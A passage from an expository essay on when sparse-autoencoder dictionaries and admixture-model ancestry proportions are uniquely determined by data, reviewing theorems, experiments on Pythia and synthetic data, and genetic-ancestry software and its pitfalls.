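This does not contradict the theorem, which gives a sufficient number of codes, not the minimum. Hillar and Sommer also prove that far fewer are enough when the codes are random. With k + 1 random codes for every support, which here means 2,240 codes in total, the dictionary is unique with probability 1. If the supports are random as well, 2,240/β codes give a unique dictionary with probability at least 1 − β, which is about 0.955 for 50,000 codes. Hillar and Sommer draw the weights uniformly between 0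 and 1, whereas Song and colleagues used Gaussian weights, but this should make little difference. The data therefore very probably determined the dictionary, and the standard SAE's low score is due to its loss or its training.

When reconstruction is exact, the choice of units no longer matters either. If x = Dz, then Mx = (MD)z for any matrix M, so the transformed activations have the same codes with transformed atoms. Dictionary learning will recover these codes as long as MD satisfies the spark condition and the data are rich enough. Hillar and Sommer illustrate this by using a random matrix to compress image patches to half their dimensions. The atoms learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the Gabor patterns. Stretching an axis can therefore change which atoms are active only when the reconstruction has errors,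 as in the earlier example with the vector (3, 2).

### The premises in a real network

All these results assume that activation vectors are weighted sums of features. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) examines when training produces such activations, using classifiers whose correct labels depend on a number of independent linear combinations of hidden variables. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are combinations, then at the lowest possible loss, the part of the activations that the classifier reads is a linear function of the hidden variables. With fewer dimensions, the best activations are generally a nonlinear function of them, which a dictionary can only approximate. In the linear case, if the hidden variables are sparse and the combinations satisfy the spark condition, each input's variables can also be recovered as a unique sparse code. The result applies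 to the layer that the classifier reads directly, which in a language model would be the last layer, but researchers often train SAEs on middle layers.

A TopK SAE limits its own codes to at most k active atoms by construction. The theorem also requires the activations themselves to come from codes with at most k active atoms, which the SAE's limit doesn't guarantee because the researcher chooses k.

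Reconstruction error is easy to measure, and in practice it is not zero. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries* extends the theory to this case by showing that small errors allow only small differences between dictionaries and between codes. For SAEs, however, the errors must be discouragingly small for this result to apply.

Song and colleagues replace the spark condition with a round-trip test. They decode a sparse code into a vector, encode that vector again, and check whether the result matches the original code. If it matches for every code with at most k active atoms, the spark condition holds, because two codes that decode to the same vector could not both be recovered. In practice, one can test only a sample of these codes. An SAE that removes negative weights can recover only codes without them, so even passing the test on all such codes would prove less than the full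 spark condition.

The witness set is the premise that nobody can check, because it concerns the unobservable codes that generated the activations. It also cannot hold for dictionaries of a realistic size. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, the witness set has about 4 · 10¹⁹⁴ codes, and even the bound for random codes is about 10⁹⁸, but a typical training run for an SAE of this size uses only a few hundred million activation vectors. Real features also do not combine freely, so most of the supports in the witness set would never occur in any text.

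The theorem also requires the learned dictionary to have as many atoms as the true one. In another synthetic test, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on data with 80 true features. Each SAE matched the true features well, with a score of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other with a score of only 0.77, since each could use its spare atoms differently. The true number of features for a language model is unknown, if there is one, so Song and colleagues treat agreement between SAEs trained on language models as empirical evidence of approximate consistency, not as something the theorem guarantees.

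### A guarantee for two trained SAEs

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid the unknown true dictionary by comparing two SAEs with each other. Let D₁ and D₂ be their dictionaries and f₁ and f₂ their encoders, trained independently on data from the same distribution. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, given unlimited data, there is a matrix Π that reorders the atoms and flips signs where necessary, such that

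‖D₁ − D₂Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

‖f₁(x) − Πf₂(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x

The definition covers the codes as well as the dictionary. It sets no upper limit on ε_D and ε_z, so any two SAEs with bounded codes satisfy it if these values are large enough. A theorem is therefore informative only if it shows that they are small. Nelson and colleagues regard this kind of agreement as a minimum requirement, since two SAEs could agree on a dictionary that has nothing to do with the network.

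Their Theorem 3.2 shows that a perfectly stable dictionary can still leave the codes undetermined. For k = 2, their construction includes the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (7, 7) can be written with either weights of 7 and 7 on the first pair or weights of 5 and 5 on the second. Replacing an encoder that uses one pair with an encoder that uses the other therefore changes the active atoms but not the reconstruction. For larger k, they put all the atoms in a k-dimensional subspace and show that every continuous encoder has such an alternative.

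The theorem proves that one specially built dictionary has ambiguous codes, which is weaker than the abstract's claim of a theoretical demonstration that SAEs are highly unstable. That dictionary can reconstruct only data close to a k-dimensional subspace, and the proof gives no reason to expect training to produce it. The theorem also allows the alternative encoder to be any continuous function, including many that a normal SAE encoder can't compute.

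Nelson and colleagues then give conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique. They relax the restricted isometry property so that, for any two inputs, the inequality must hold only for codes that use atoms active on at least one of them. This approximate version can be estimated from a sample, but it guarantees nothing about inputs from a different distribution.

Theorem 3.6 combines this with conditions on the data. For each atom, there must be two supports that have only that atom in common, which is how the intersecting planes determined d₁. No two atoms may always occur together. On each support, the weights must vary enough to fill a region of k-dimensional space. If the reconstruction error is also at most a small enough ε on almost every input, the two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes, and the differences go to zero as ε does. Like Hillar and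 Sommer's proof, the proof first matches subspaces and then uses their intersections to match atoms.

The requirement on ε is severe. The theorem requires that

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2))

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on δ, and ζ measures how varied the weights are. In the most favorable case, δ is 0 and α is 1. For activation vectors of length 1, ζ can then be at most about 1, so with k = 40 the error may not exceed 1/(24√40), or about 0.007. The lowest mean squared error that Nelson and colleagues report for a language model is 0.148, which corresponds to an error of about 0.38. Real SAEs are thus more than fifty times outside the range that the theorem covers.

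Nelson and colleagues also had to repair the proof after the paper was accepted. While formalizing it in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, they found that their original assumption about varied weights was too weak, so they replaced it with the one described above. The change makes ζ much smaller, because the new argument divides the volume of each region by the number of possible supports. Lean has verified the part of the proof that matches subspaces and atoms, but not the step that derives that part's starting point from the new assumption.

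### Three obstacles and three changes

The theorem does not apply to unmodified SAEs, but it indicates what might make them more stable. Nelson and colleagues identify three obstacles and propose a change to the TopK SAE for each.

- Weights cannot be negative, so SAEs often learn pairs of atoms that point in opposite directions. Such a pair has a coherence of 1 and uses two atoms for one line. The remedy is AbsTopK, which keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs.
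- Atoms that are active together may be too similar for their weights to be determined. Nelson and colleagues add a penalty to the loss that pushes such atoms toward right angles.
- The encoder computes each atom's weight separately, so atoms that overlap interfere with each other's readings. A multistep encoder feeds its code back into itself, which lets it correct for this. It computes z⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopK(Vz⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − b)) five times, starting from zero, with a learned matrix V.

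The SAE with the first two changes is called iSAE (identifiable SAE), and the one with all three is iSAE-ME. Nelson and colleagues trained each version several times with different seeds. Their synthetic data came from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. The real data were activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, also in 768 dimensions, and the SAEs had 4,096 atoms and k = 40. In the table, dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms from two runs. Code overlap is the number of matched atoms active in both runs on the same input, divided by the number active in at least one.

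| | TopK | AbsTopK | iSAE | iSAE-ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: squared error | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.001 |
| Synthetic: dictionary similarity | 0.606 | 0.935 | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| Synthetic: code overlap | 0.113 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.997 |
| Pythia: squared error | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.148 |
| Pythia: dictionary similarity | 0.813 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.797 |
| Pythia: code overlap | 0.398 | 0.631 | 0.526 | 0.375 |

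On the synthetic data, the full version recovers almost the same dictionary and codes every time. The large improvement from TopK to AbsTopK is partly due to how the data were made. The synthetic weights are negative half the time, so a TopK SAE would need 8,192 atoms to represent both signs, but it had only 4,096.

The multistep encoder accounts for the remaining gain. To test whether the dictionary or the encoder caused the low code overlap, Nelson and colleagues computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a conventional algorithm that adds one atom at a time. With the AbsTopK dictionaries, this raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.914. Those dictionaries were already good enough to give consistent codes, but the simple encoder could not compute those codes.

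None of this carries over to Pythia. There, iSAE-ME has the lowest reconstruction error but the least consistent dictionaries and codes, slightly less consistent than those of plain TopK. Allowing negative weights is the only change that improves consistency, and AbsTopK without the other changes is the most stable version. The results for DINOv2, a vision model, are similar, with dictionary similarities of 0.836 for TopK, 0.862 for AbsTopK and 0.807 for iSAE-ME, although the penalty raised code overlap from 0.524 to 0.585. No version has both a lower error and a more stable dictionary than TopK on either model.

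Nelson and colleagues suspect that training is the main remaining problem, because iSAE-ME reconstructs the activations well and so must be expressive enough. They also think the SAEs may be too small. Another explanation is that real activations have no exact sparse dictionary of any size, in which case a better encoder could simply offer more ways of fitting them. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. Matching pursuit does not help either, since on Pythia it gave less consistent codes than the SAEs' own encoders.

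It is also unclear whether the SAEs meet the approximate isometry condition. The penalty uses the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosines between 80 atoms. The eigenvalues all equal 1 if the atoms are at right angles, and at least one is 0 if the atoms are linearly dependent. Nelson and colleagues report the eigenvalues' average squared deviation from 1, which the penalty lowered from 0.183 to 0.114 on Pythia. Random atoms would score about 0.10, so 0.114 is a good average. But the theorem depends on the eigenvalue farthest from 1, and a single eigenvalue of 0 among 80 adds only 0.0125 to the average.

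### When features are not sparse or not independent

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must satisfy for any data, without assuming that the data come from a sparse dictionary. The conditions apply under an L1 penalty, with atoms of length 1 and no negative weights.

For two atoms, one condition relates the angle between them to how they are used. Let c be the cosine between atoms i and j, and let w be the average weight of atom j, which is sometimes zero. On the inputs where atom i is inactive, suppose the weight of j ranges from l to h. Then an optimal dictionary must satisfy

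l/w − 1 ≤ −c ≤ h/w − 1

If the two atoms are independent and sparse, l is 0 and h is usually more than twice the average, so any angle is allowed. If instead i stands for "dog" and j for "labrador", then "labrador" is inactive whenever "dog" is, and both l and h are 0. The condition then requires c = 1, which means the two atoms are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both features in this form.

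Suppose "dog" has direction (1, 0) and being a labrador adds (0, 1), both with strength 1. As with the two features that always occurred together, representing a labrador with the single composed direction (0.71, 0.71) has a lower L1 penalty than using two separate atoms, so the second atom shifts to that direction. Reconstruction stays exact because no input contains the labrador direction without the dog direction. The "dog" atom is now active on every dog except labradors. This is feature absorption, which researchers had observed in SAEs before there was a theory of it. The conditions of Theorem 3.6 fail for the original pair as well, since no two supports can have "labrador" alone in common.

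Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE trained on the eighth layer of GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of features. When he applied the same SAE to French or German text, to code or to other layers, violations appeared, often between features that had become hierarchical on the new data. The conditions seem to describe real SAEs well, at least on data like their training data. The absence of overlapping "dog" and "labrador" features is therefore weak evidence about whether the network represents them that way, because the loss would have removed such features in either case.

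The same analysis explains the opposite pairs that Nelson and colleagues try to avoid. For data that vary along a single line, Dorrell shows that the best SAE uses one atom if the variable is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, and two opposite atoms otherwise. This is because the best position for the constant vector b′ is the median of the data. If more than half of the inputs lie at one end, the median is there too, and all other inputs are on the same side of it. Opposite atoms may therefore mean only that a property is present too often to count as sparse. These results hold for the best possible codes, which an SAE's encoder does not necessarily find, and the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

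### Spurious minima

Training may also fail to reach the optimum. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) gives an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together, and a TopK SAE with two atoms and k = 1. An optimal SAE gives each feature its own atom and reconstructs both exactly. Suppose instead that the first atom's encoder adds the two coordinates, its direction is (0.5, 0.5), and the second atom is never active. Each feature then activates the first atom with weight 1, so the SAE returns (0.5, 0.5) for either one, with a squared error of 0.5.

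No small change to the weights lowers the loss. The single direction is already the best compromise between the two features, and after a small change the second atom still isn't selected as the one active atom, so training doesn't update it. A local minimum with a higher loss than the best solution is called spurious. Two seeds can end up in different spurious minima even when the data determine the dictionary, which is one way SAEs can disagree even though the theorems hold.

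Tang and colleagues prove that, for very sparse data, many of the ways several features can share one atom correspond to partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss. Changing both together might lower it, so training may not get stuck at every one. A common remedy is to restart inactive atoms in directions that the SAE reconstructs badly. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this led to a lower final loss than ordinary training.

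They also show that an SAE can reach zero reconstruction error without learning any true feature. Their loss contains no sparsity penalty, which makes this result less surprising. A ReLU SAE with two atoms per axis, one pointing each way, reconstructs every vector perfectly, whatever the features are. If only one atom may be active, however, the SAE needs an atom along a feature to reconstruct inputs containing only that feature exactly, by the argument about lines through the origin. The severity of the problem therefore depends on how strictly the SAE enforces sparsity.

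Tang and colleagues' results on synthetic data fit this. They generated 768-dimensional activations from 1,000 features, each absent 99 percent of the time, and trained SAEs with 16,000 atoms. They counted a feature as recovered if some atom had a cosine above 0.95 with it. The TopK SAE recovered 84.9 percent of the features, while the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. In the ReLU SAE, the best match for a feature had an average cosine of 0.205, not far above the roughly 0.15 expected from random directions, so its training may have failed for reasons unrelated to the theory. Tying some atoms to known features during training, similar to using anchors in admixture models, raised the TopK SAE's recovery of the remaining features to 87.6 percent.

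## Why ancestry proportions in admixture models are not unique

Admixture models in population genetics also describe data as weighted sums of unknown components. The data are the genomes of many individuals, and the components are K ancestral populations. The weights are ancestry proportions, the shares of an individual's genome that the model assigns to each population. These weights need not be sparse, so only other constraints can make the decomposition unique, mainly the requirement that proportions and allele frequencies lie between 0 and 1.

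### The admixture model

A genetic marker is a position in the genome where people differ, and the variants there are called alleles. Most studies use single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), markers where a single DNA letter varies, usually between two alleles. A person inherits one copy of the marker from each parent and so carries a given allele 0, 1 or 2 times. Allele frequencies differ between populations that have lived apart for a long time. An allele that makes up 70 percent of the copies in one population and 30 percent in another is weak evidence of one person's ancestry, but thousands of such markers together can be strong evidence.

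The most widely used program for estimating ancestry proportions is STRUCTURE, which Pritchard, Stephens and Donnelly introduced in 2000. In *Review of the Forensic Applicability of Biostatistical Methods for Inferring Ancestry*, Tvedebrink (2022) counted more than 30,000 citations of their paper. ADMIXTURE, a later program based on a similar model, can handle hundreds of thousands of markers.

The admixture model suits African Americans well, as Lawson, van Dorp and Falush (2018) explain in *A tutorial on how not to over-interpret STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE bar plots*. Most of their ancestors 500 years ago were either Africans or Europeans, two groups that had had little genetic contact for tens of thousands of years. Given markers from West Africans, African Americans and Europeans, STRUCTURE finds two ancestral populations and assigns African Americans an average of 18 percent of their ancestry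 from the European one.

Let qᵢₖ be the share of individual i's genome that comes from population k, and let pₖₘ be the frequency of one chosen allele at marker m in that population. The expected frequency of the allele in individual i is

πᵢₘ = qᵢ₁p₁ₘ + qᵢ₂p₂ₘ + … + qᵢₖpₖₘ

where the sum runs over all K populations. Each individual's proportions sum to 1. The model treats the individual's two copies as independent draws, each of which is the chosen allele with probability π. If π is 0.46, the individual carries two copies with probability 0.46² ≈ 0.21, one copy with probability 0.50 and none with probability 0.29.

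The researcher chooses K, and the program estimates both q and p from the observed counts. It judges them by their likelihood, the probability that they give to those counts. If x is the number of copies an individual carries, the logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant, the sum of

x log π + (2 − x) log(1 − π)

over all individuals and markers. ADMIXTURE looks for the q and p with the highest likelihood. STRUCTURE combines the likelihood with a prior distribution, draws many samples of q and p from the resulting posterior distribution, and reports their average.

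### Different proportions with the same likelihood

The likelihood contains q and p only through π. As Cabreros and Storey (2019) note in *A Likelihood-Free Estimator of Population Structure*, this limits every maximum-likelihood method, because two solutions with the same π fit any possible data equally well. Take one marker, two individuals and two populations, A and B:

| Solution | Individual 1 (A, B) | Individual 2 (A, B) | Frequency in A | Frequency in B |
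|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate frequencies | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Unmixed individuals | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Extreme frequencies | 0.54, 0.46 | 0.46, 0.54 | 0 | 1 |

With moderate frequencies, π is 0.6 · 0.3 + 0.4 · 0.7 = 0.46 for individual 1 and 0.4 · 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.7 = 0.54 for individual 2. The other two solutions give the same values, so the same genotypes could come from two thoroughly mixed people or from two people with no admixture.

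These are only three of infinitely many solutions. Individuals 1 and 2 have frequencies of 0.46 and 0.54. Each is a mixture of the two populations, so both values must lie between the population frequencies, A and B. If A is the lower frequency, it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.46, and B can be anywhere from 0.54 to 1. Individual 1's share of population A is (B − 0.46)/(B − A), which is 1 when A is 0.46 and falls to about 0.15 when A is 0 and B is 0.54.

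Heinzel, Baumdicker and Pfaffelhuber (2025), in *Revealing the range of equally likely estimates in the admixture model*, describe this freedom for any number of populations. Let q be the matrix with one row per individual and p the matrix with one row per population. For any invertible matrix S with K rows and K columns,

qp = (qS)(S⁻¹p)

which is the same identity that lets a dictionary without sparsity exchange its atoms for others. Here, the rows of S must sum to 1, so that each individual's new proportions still do, and every entry of qS and S⁻¹p must lie between 0 and 1. S itself may contain negative numbers. In the example, the matrix with rows (3, −2) and (−2, 3) turns the moderate solution into the one with unmixed individuals, and the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) turns it into the one with extreme frequencies.

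If S only reorders the populations, the result is label switching. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps the names A and B without changing anyone's ancestry. Two runs of STRUCTURE may number the same populations differently, so researchers use programs such as pong to match the populations before comparing the runs. Other choices of S create populations with different allele frequencies, so renumbering cannot undo them.

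Adding more markers and individuals like the ones in this example would not make the solution unique. The matrix that leads to the extreme solution is allowed for any number of markers, as long as every allele frequency in both populations lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The matrix that leads to unmixed individuals is allowed for any number of individuals, as long as their ancestry proportions all lie between 0.4 and 0.6. To rule out these matrices, the data would have to include allele frequencies or ancestry proportions outside these ranges.

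Geneticists knew that ancestry proportions might not be unique long before anyone had worked out the set of solutions. Wu, Liu and Zhao (2006), in *PSMIX*, warned that individual admixture may not be identifiable unless the sample includes the ancestral populations or stand-ins for them. They stressed that this difficulty is inherent in the problem and that no statistical method removes it.

### Anchors

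Cabreros and Storey discuss two anchor conditions that can make the solution unique. The first is that every population has at least one anchor individual, whose ancestry is from that population only. The second is that every population has at least one anchor marker, which has an allele that occurs in that population only.

On the line between 0 and 1, anchor individuals stop the populations from moving inward. If an unmixed member of A is at 0.46, A cannot move closer to B, because that individual would then lie outside the segment between A and B. Anchor markers stop the populations from moving outward, because a frequency of 0 or 1 cannot become more extreme.

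*Necessary and sufficient conditions for identifiability in the admixture model* (van Waaij, 2022) proves that the model is identifiable if one of its two matrices meets an anchor condition and the other meets an independence condition.

- Theorem 2 assumes an anchor individual for every population. It also requires that no mixture of the populations have the same allele frequencies as a different mixture of them.
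- Theorem 4 assumes an anchor marker for every population. It also requires that no population's proportions, listed across all individuals, be a weighted sum of the other populations' proportions.

In either case, two solutions that satisfy the assumptions and give the same π can differ only by label switching. The theorems also show that both solutions have the same K, so this does not need to be assumed.

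The proof of Theorem 2 is geometric. Each individual is represented as a point whose coordinates are the values of π at all markers. With three populations, the individuals lie in a triangle whose corners are the populations. If each population has an unmixed member, the corners are among the individuals' points, so the triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the data. Any other solution with anchor individuals must have the same triangle and therefore the same corners. Theorem 4 uses a similar argument with cones.

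Cabreros and Storey had already claimed that either kind of anchor is enough, but van Waaij objects to their proof. They reorder the markers so that an anchor marker for each population comes first. The top K rows of the frequency matrix then form a diagonal matrix, from which they calculate the proportions. This does not rule out a competing solution with anchors at other markers, or with different frequencies at the same ones. Van Waaij proves the claim under a slightly weaker independence condition.

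The theorems guarantee uniqueness only among solutions that have anchors. In the worked example, only the solution with frequencies 0.46 and 0.54 has an anchor individual for each population, and only the solution with frequencies 0 and 1 gives each population an allele of its own. Each assumption therefore selects a single solution, but the two solutions differ, and the data cannot show which assumption is true.

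Van Waaij proves more generally that if all allele frequencies in a population stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, there is an equally good solution in which that population has no anchor individual. He considers the anchor requirement quite restrictive, but leaves open whether a weaker condition could replace it. If the model allows no admixture, so that every individual belongs to exactly one population, it is enough for uniqueness that each population has a member and no two populations have identical allele frequencies.

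*Consistency and Central Limit Results for the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (Heinzel, 2025) shows that when K = 2, the solution is unique, apart from label switching, exactly when each population has an unmixed individual and an allele that the other lacks. The proof uses an allele missing from each population, but the printed statement of the result mentions only alleles missing from population 1, which is not enough. Suppose two markers have frequencies 1 and 0 in population 1 and 0.5 and 0.5 in population 2. An unmixed member of population 2 then looks exactly like an equal mixture of population 1 and a third population with frequencies 0 and 1.

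Fixing the allele frequencies in advance, usually from reference samples, can also remove the ambiguity. *Testing for Single-Population Ancestry in the Admixture Model* (2026) uses this supervised setting, where only the proportions are unknown and S can no longer alter the populations. The reference populations must still be independent. If population 3 has the same frequencies as an equal mixture of populations 1 and 2 at every marker, someone with all their ancestry from population 3 cannot be distinguished from someone with half from each of the other two.

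Cabreros and Storey tested their program, ALStructure, on simulated data with known proportions and found that its estimates were often close to the truth even when the anchor conditions were far from satisfied. It did best when many individuals were nearly unmixed, and worst when most individuals had nearly all their ancestry from one population and hardly any from another. In the latter case, the three other programs they tested also missed the true proportions by a wide margin.

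### How wide the range is

Heinzel and colleagues wrote EMALAM, a program that measures how much the proportions can vary. It starts from the output of STRUCTURE or ADMIXTURE and searches for matrices S that keep all entries between 0 and 1. The user can have it find the smallest or largest average share of one population in a group of individuals, or make those individuals as mixed or as unmixed as possible, measured by the entropy of their proportions.

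For K = 2, there is an exact formula. Let u and U be the smallest and largest ratio of an allele's frequency in population 2 to its frequency in population 1, over all markers and both alleles at each. Let v and V be the smallest and largest ratio of an individual's share of population 1 to their share of population 2. For an individual with estimated shares q₁ and q₂, the share of population 1 can then take any value between

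(U − 1)(q₁ − vq₂)/(U + v) and (1 + V)(q₁ + uq₂)/(u + V)

If we start from the moderate solution in the worked example, u is 3/7, U is 7/3, v is 2/3 and V is 3/2. For individual 1, the formula gives the same limits as before, 0.15 and 1. Heinzel and colleagues found no such formula for K above 2, so EMALAM searches numerically.

The rest of the data affects an individual's range only through these four extremes, so adding thousands of ordinary markers leaves the range unchanged, but adding a few unusual ones can change it a lot. In a simulation with 100 individuals and 1,000 markers, Heinzel and colleagues added two markers. One had frequencies of 0.01 and 0.1 in the two populations, and the other had frequencies of 0.9 and 0.99. They also added two nearly unmixed individuals, with proportions (0.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 0.01). The next table shows how, according to the formula, the same additions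 would change the range for individual 1 in the worked example.

| Added to the data | Smallest share of A | Largest share of A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Two near-anchor markers | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Two near-anchor individuals | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Near-anchors of both kinds narrow the range from 0.85 to 0.11. Markers alone leave the upper limit at 1, because an equally good solution can always treat the individual with the highest share of a population as an unmixed member of it.

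Heinzel and colleagues tested how much this matters for real data, using 91 people from Great Britain and 107 from Spain in the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection of human genomes. They set K to 2, ran STRUCTURE 20 times on 55 markers that other researchers had selected for inferring ancestry, and used pong to remove label switching. The runs fell into three groups of similar results, but they differed from each other much less than the equally likely solutions that EMALAM found.

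Someone who looked only at the 20 runs would have concluded that the proportions were well determined. The runs probably agreed closely because STRUCTURE reports an average. If each run samples widely from the equally likely solutions, the averages will be similar even though the individual samples are not. The prior can also favor some of these solutions over others. Repeated runs can therefore agree even when the data don't rule out the alternatives.

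The range was about as wide with a much larger set of SNPs (71,185 in the paper's text, 140,356 in the figure caption). STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE gave similar proportions for these data, but the range of equally likely solutions around the ADMIXTURE estimate was too narrow to see in the plot.

This does not mean that ADMIXTURE's estimates are better supported, because they often lie at the edge of the permitted range. In a separate analysis of all 2,504 people in the collection, Heinzel gives the example of a British individual for whom ADMIXTURE estimated a 0.000010 share of ancestry from one population. EMALAM treats anyone with such an estimate as an anchor individual, and any allele with an estimated frequency near 0 or 1 as a potential anchor marker. If the estimate contains anchor individuals and anchor markers for both populations, U and V are very large and u and v are close to 0, so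 the two limits in the formula nearly coincide. Averaging makes such extreme values less likely in STRUCTURE's output.

Heinzel and colleagues warn that these anchors may be spurious and give false confidence, because with tens of thousands of markers and a limited sample, some estimated frequencies could reach 0 or 1 by chance. EMALAM searches only for solutions with exactly the same π as its starting point, so it misses any that fit slightly worse or even better. Heinzel and colleagues recommend running STRUCTURE or ADMIXTURE several times and applying EMALAM to each distinct result.

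Heinzel and colleagues also analyzed 126,010 markers from Spaniards, Tuscans and Utah residents with northern European ancestry, using K = 3. From one STRUCTURE result, EMALAM produced four versions with the same likelihood, which minimized or maximized either the Spanish ancestry component or the amount of admixture. Readers could draw quite different conclusions about how mixed these groups are, depending on which version they saw. Heinzel and colleagues note that the number of equally good solutions grows with K, and recommend keeping K as small as possible.

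Ordinary error bars do not solve the problem of non-uniqueness. Heinzel proves that as the numbers of individuals and markers grow, the estimate approaches the set of solutions that give almost the true π, but not any particular solution in that set. The standard theorem for calculating uncertainty therefore cannot apply when q and p are both unknown, though it does apply in a semi-supervised setting, where the ancestries of many individuals and the frequencies of many markers are already known.

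### From proportions to history

Researchers usually show ancestry proportions as a bar plot, with one vertical bar per person, divided into K colors. Even when the proportions are unique, a color may not correspond to a population that once existed, and a bar with several colors may not be evidence that such populations mixed, because the model can fit data from histories that it does not describe.

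Lawson and colleagues simulated three histories with 13 populations each. In all three, the question is where the population P2 came from.

- Recent admixture: P2 formed recently as a mixture of 50 percent P1, 35 percent P3 and 15 percent P4.
- Ghost admixture: P2 is about half P1 and half an unsampled population whose closest relative is P3.
- Recent bottleneck: P1 and P2 descend from the same population, but P1 later shrank to a small number of people, which changed its allele frequencies rapidly by chance.

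With K = 11, ADMIXTURE gave almost identical bar plots for all three scenarios, each showing P2 as a mixture of P1, P3 and P4. Only the plot for recent admixture matches the true history. In the ghost scenario, P3 and P4 contributed nothing to P2, and their colors appear because they are the closest available relatives of the missing population. Tvedebrink warns that this can easily happen in forensic work, where the reference data often cover only major populations.

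Researchers have made the same mistake with real data. The Ari of Ethiopia include two occupational groups, Blacksmiths and Cultivators. In ADMIXTURE plots, the Blacksmiths looked like an unmixed ancestral population and the Cultivators like a mixture, and two research teams tentatively concluded that the groups had different origins. A third team, led by van Dorp, used other methods and found a common origin. The Blacksmiths had gone through a population bottleneck, probably because they were marginalized, and once the analysis accounted for this, the two groups had almost identical ancestry.

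Looking for unmixed individuals in the output is not a good test either, because in most data sets STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE find unmixed representatives of every population, even in species where mixing is common. Lawson and colleagues explain that if everyone in a group has some admixture, the model usually shifts the ancestral frequencies to absorb the part they share. For example, all non-African people have a few percent Neanderthal ancestry, but it does not show up in a bar plot because they all share it. An apparent anchor individual may therefore look unmixed only because of how the model was fitted.

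The number of populations, K, is also partly the researcher's choice. *Softwares and methods for estimating genetic ancestry in human populations* describes K as perhaps the most critical setting in STRUCTURE, and Tvedebrink notes that only heuristics exist for choosing it. Lawson and colleagues argue that real data never have a true K. Populations may change gradually with distance, or contain smaller groups within larger ones, and different events may have shaped them at different times. Researchers commonly compare plots for several values of K, but this makes it easier to find a plot that supports what they already believed.

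Inferred ancestry also depends on who is sampled. Lawson and colleagues compare two studies of worldwide genetic variation, one with far more Melanesians than the other. With K = 2, the two ancestral populations in the study with many Melanesians were Papua New Guinea and a combined western Eurasia and Africa. In the study with few Melanesians, Native Americans appeared as an unmixed group instead. Neither result separated Africans from everyone else, because sub-Saharan Africans were only a small part of both samples, even though the migration out of Africa is arguably the most important event recorded in these data. With K = 6, both studies distinguished the same five continental groups, but the sixth population split the Melanesians in the study with many Melanesians and the Native Americans in the other.

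In an analysis that focused on Melanesians and included the French as the only Europeans, the French appeared as a mixture of East Asians and Melanesians for every K from 2 to 9, and as a separate population only at K = 10. Giving a small group its own population usually improves the model's fit only slightly, because the group contributes so little to the total likelihood.

To detect such problems, Lawson and colleagues developed badMIXTURE, which checks the proportions against information that ADMIXTURE does not use. For each stretch of a person's genome, another program finds the sampled individual most closely related to them there. The person's palette records how often these relatives come from each group. If the admixture model is right, a mixed person's palette should be an average of the ancestral populations' palettes, weighted by the ancestry proportions. badMIXTURE finds the best-fitting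 ancestral palettes and examines the remaining errors, or residuals.

Under recent admixture, a member of P2 shares an ancestral source with a member of P1 at 50 percent of positions. Two members of P2 share one at only 0.5² + 0.35² + 0.15² = 39.5 percent, so they may be less closely related to each other than to members of P1. In the ghost and bottleneck scenarios, members of P2 are more closely related to each other than the recent admixture model predicts, so the residuals showed a clear pattern in those two scenarios and none under recent admixture. Telling the ghost and bottleneck scenarios apart was harder and depended on the estimated ancestral palettes.

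badMIXTURE can reveal that the admixture model is wrong, but its residuals cannot help to choose between equally likely solutions. It fits the palettes as AX, where A contains the ancestry proportions and X the ancestral palettes. Replacing A with AS and X with S⁻¹X leaves the product and the residuals unchanged. Only the ancestral palettes differ, and a solution that requires negative entries in them would at least be suspect.

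## How far dictionary features resemble ancestral populations

A dictionary without sparsity is ambiguous in the same way as ancestry proportions, because both models rebuild each row of a data matrix as a weighted sum of unknown components shared by all rows. The table matches the parts of the two models by their definitions.

| | Admixture model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Row of the data | An individual | A token |
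| Column of the data | A genetic marker | A coordinate of the activation vector |
| Component | An ancestral population, described by its allele frequencies | An atom |
| Weights | Ancestry proportions | Sparse code |
| Number of components | K | Number of atoms, m |
| Constraint on the weights | Not negative, sum to 1 | Not negative, mostly zero |
| Constraint on the components | Frequencies between 0 and 1 | Length 1 |
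| Harmless ambiguity | Label switching | Reordering |
| Case with a single component | Anchor individual | Token with one active atom |

### One factorization, different constraints

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the activation vectors minus the constant b′, and let Z be the matrix whose rows are their codes. An SAE then approximates X by ZDᵀ, just as the admixture model describes allele frequencies as the product qp.

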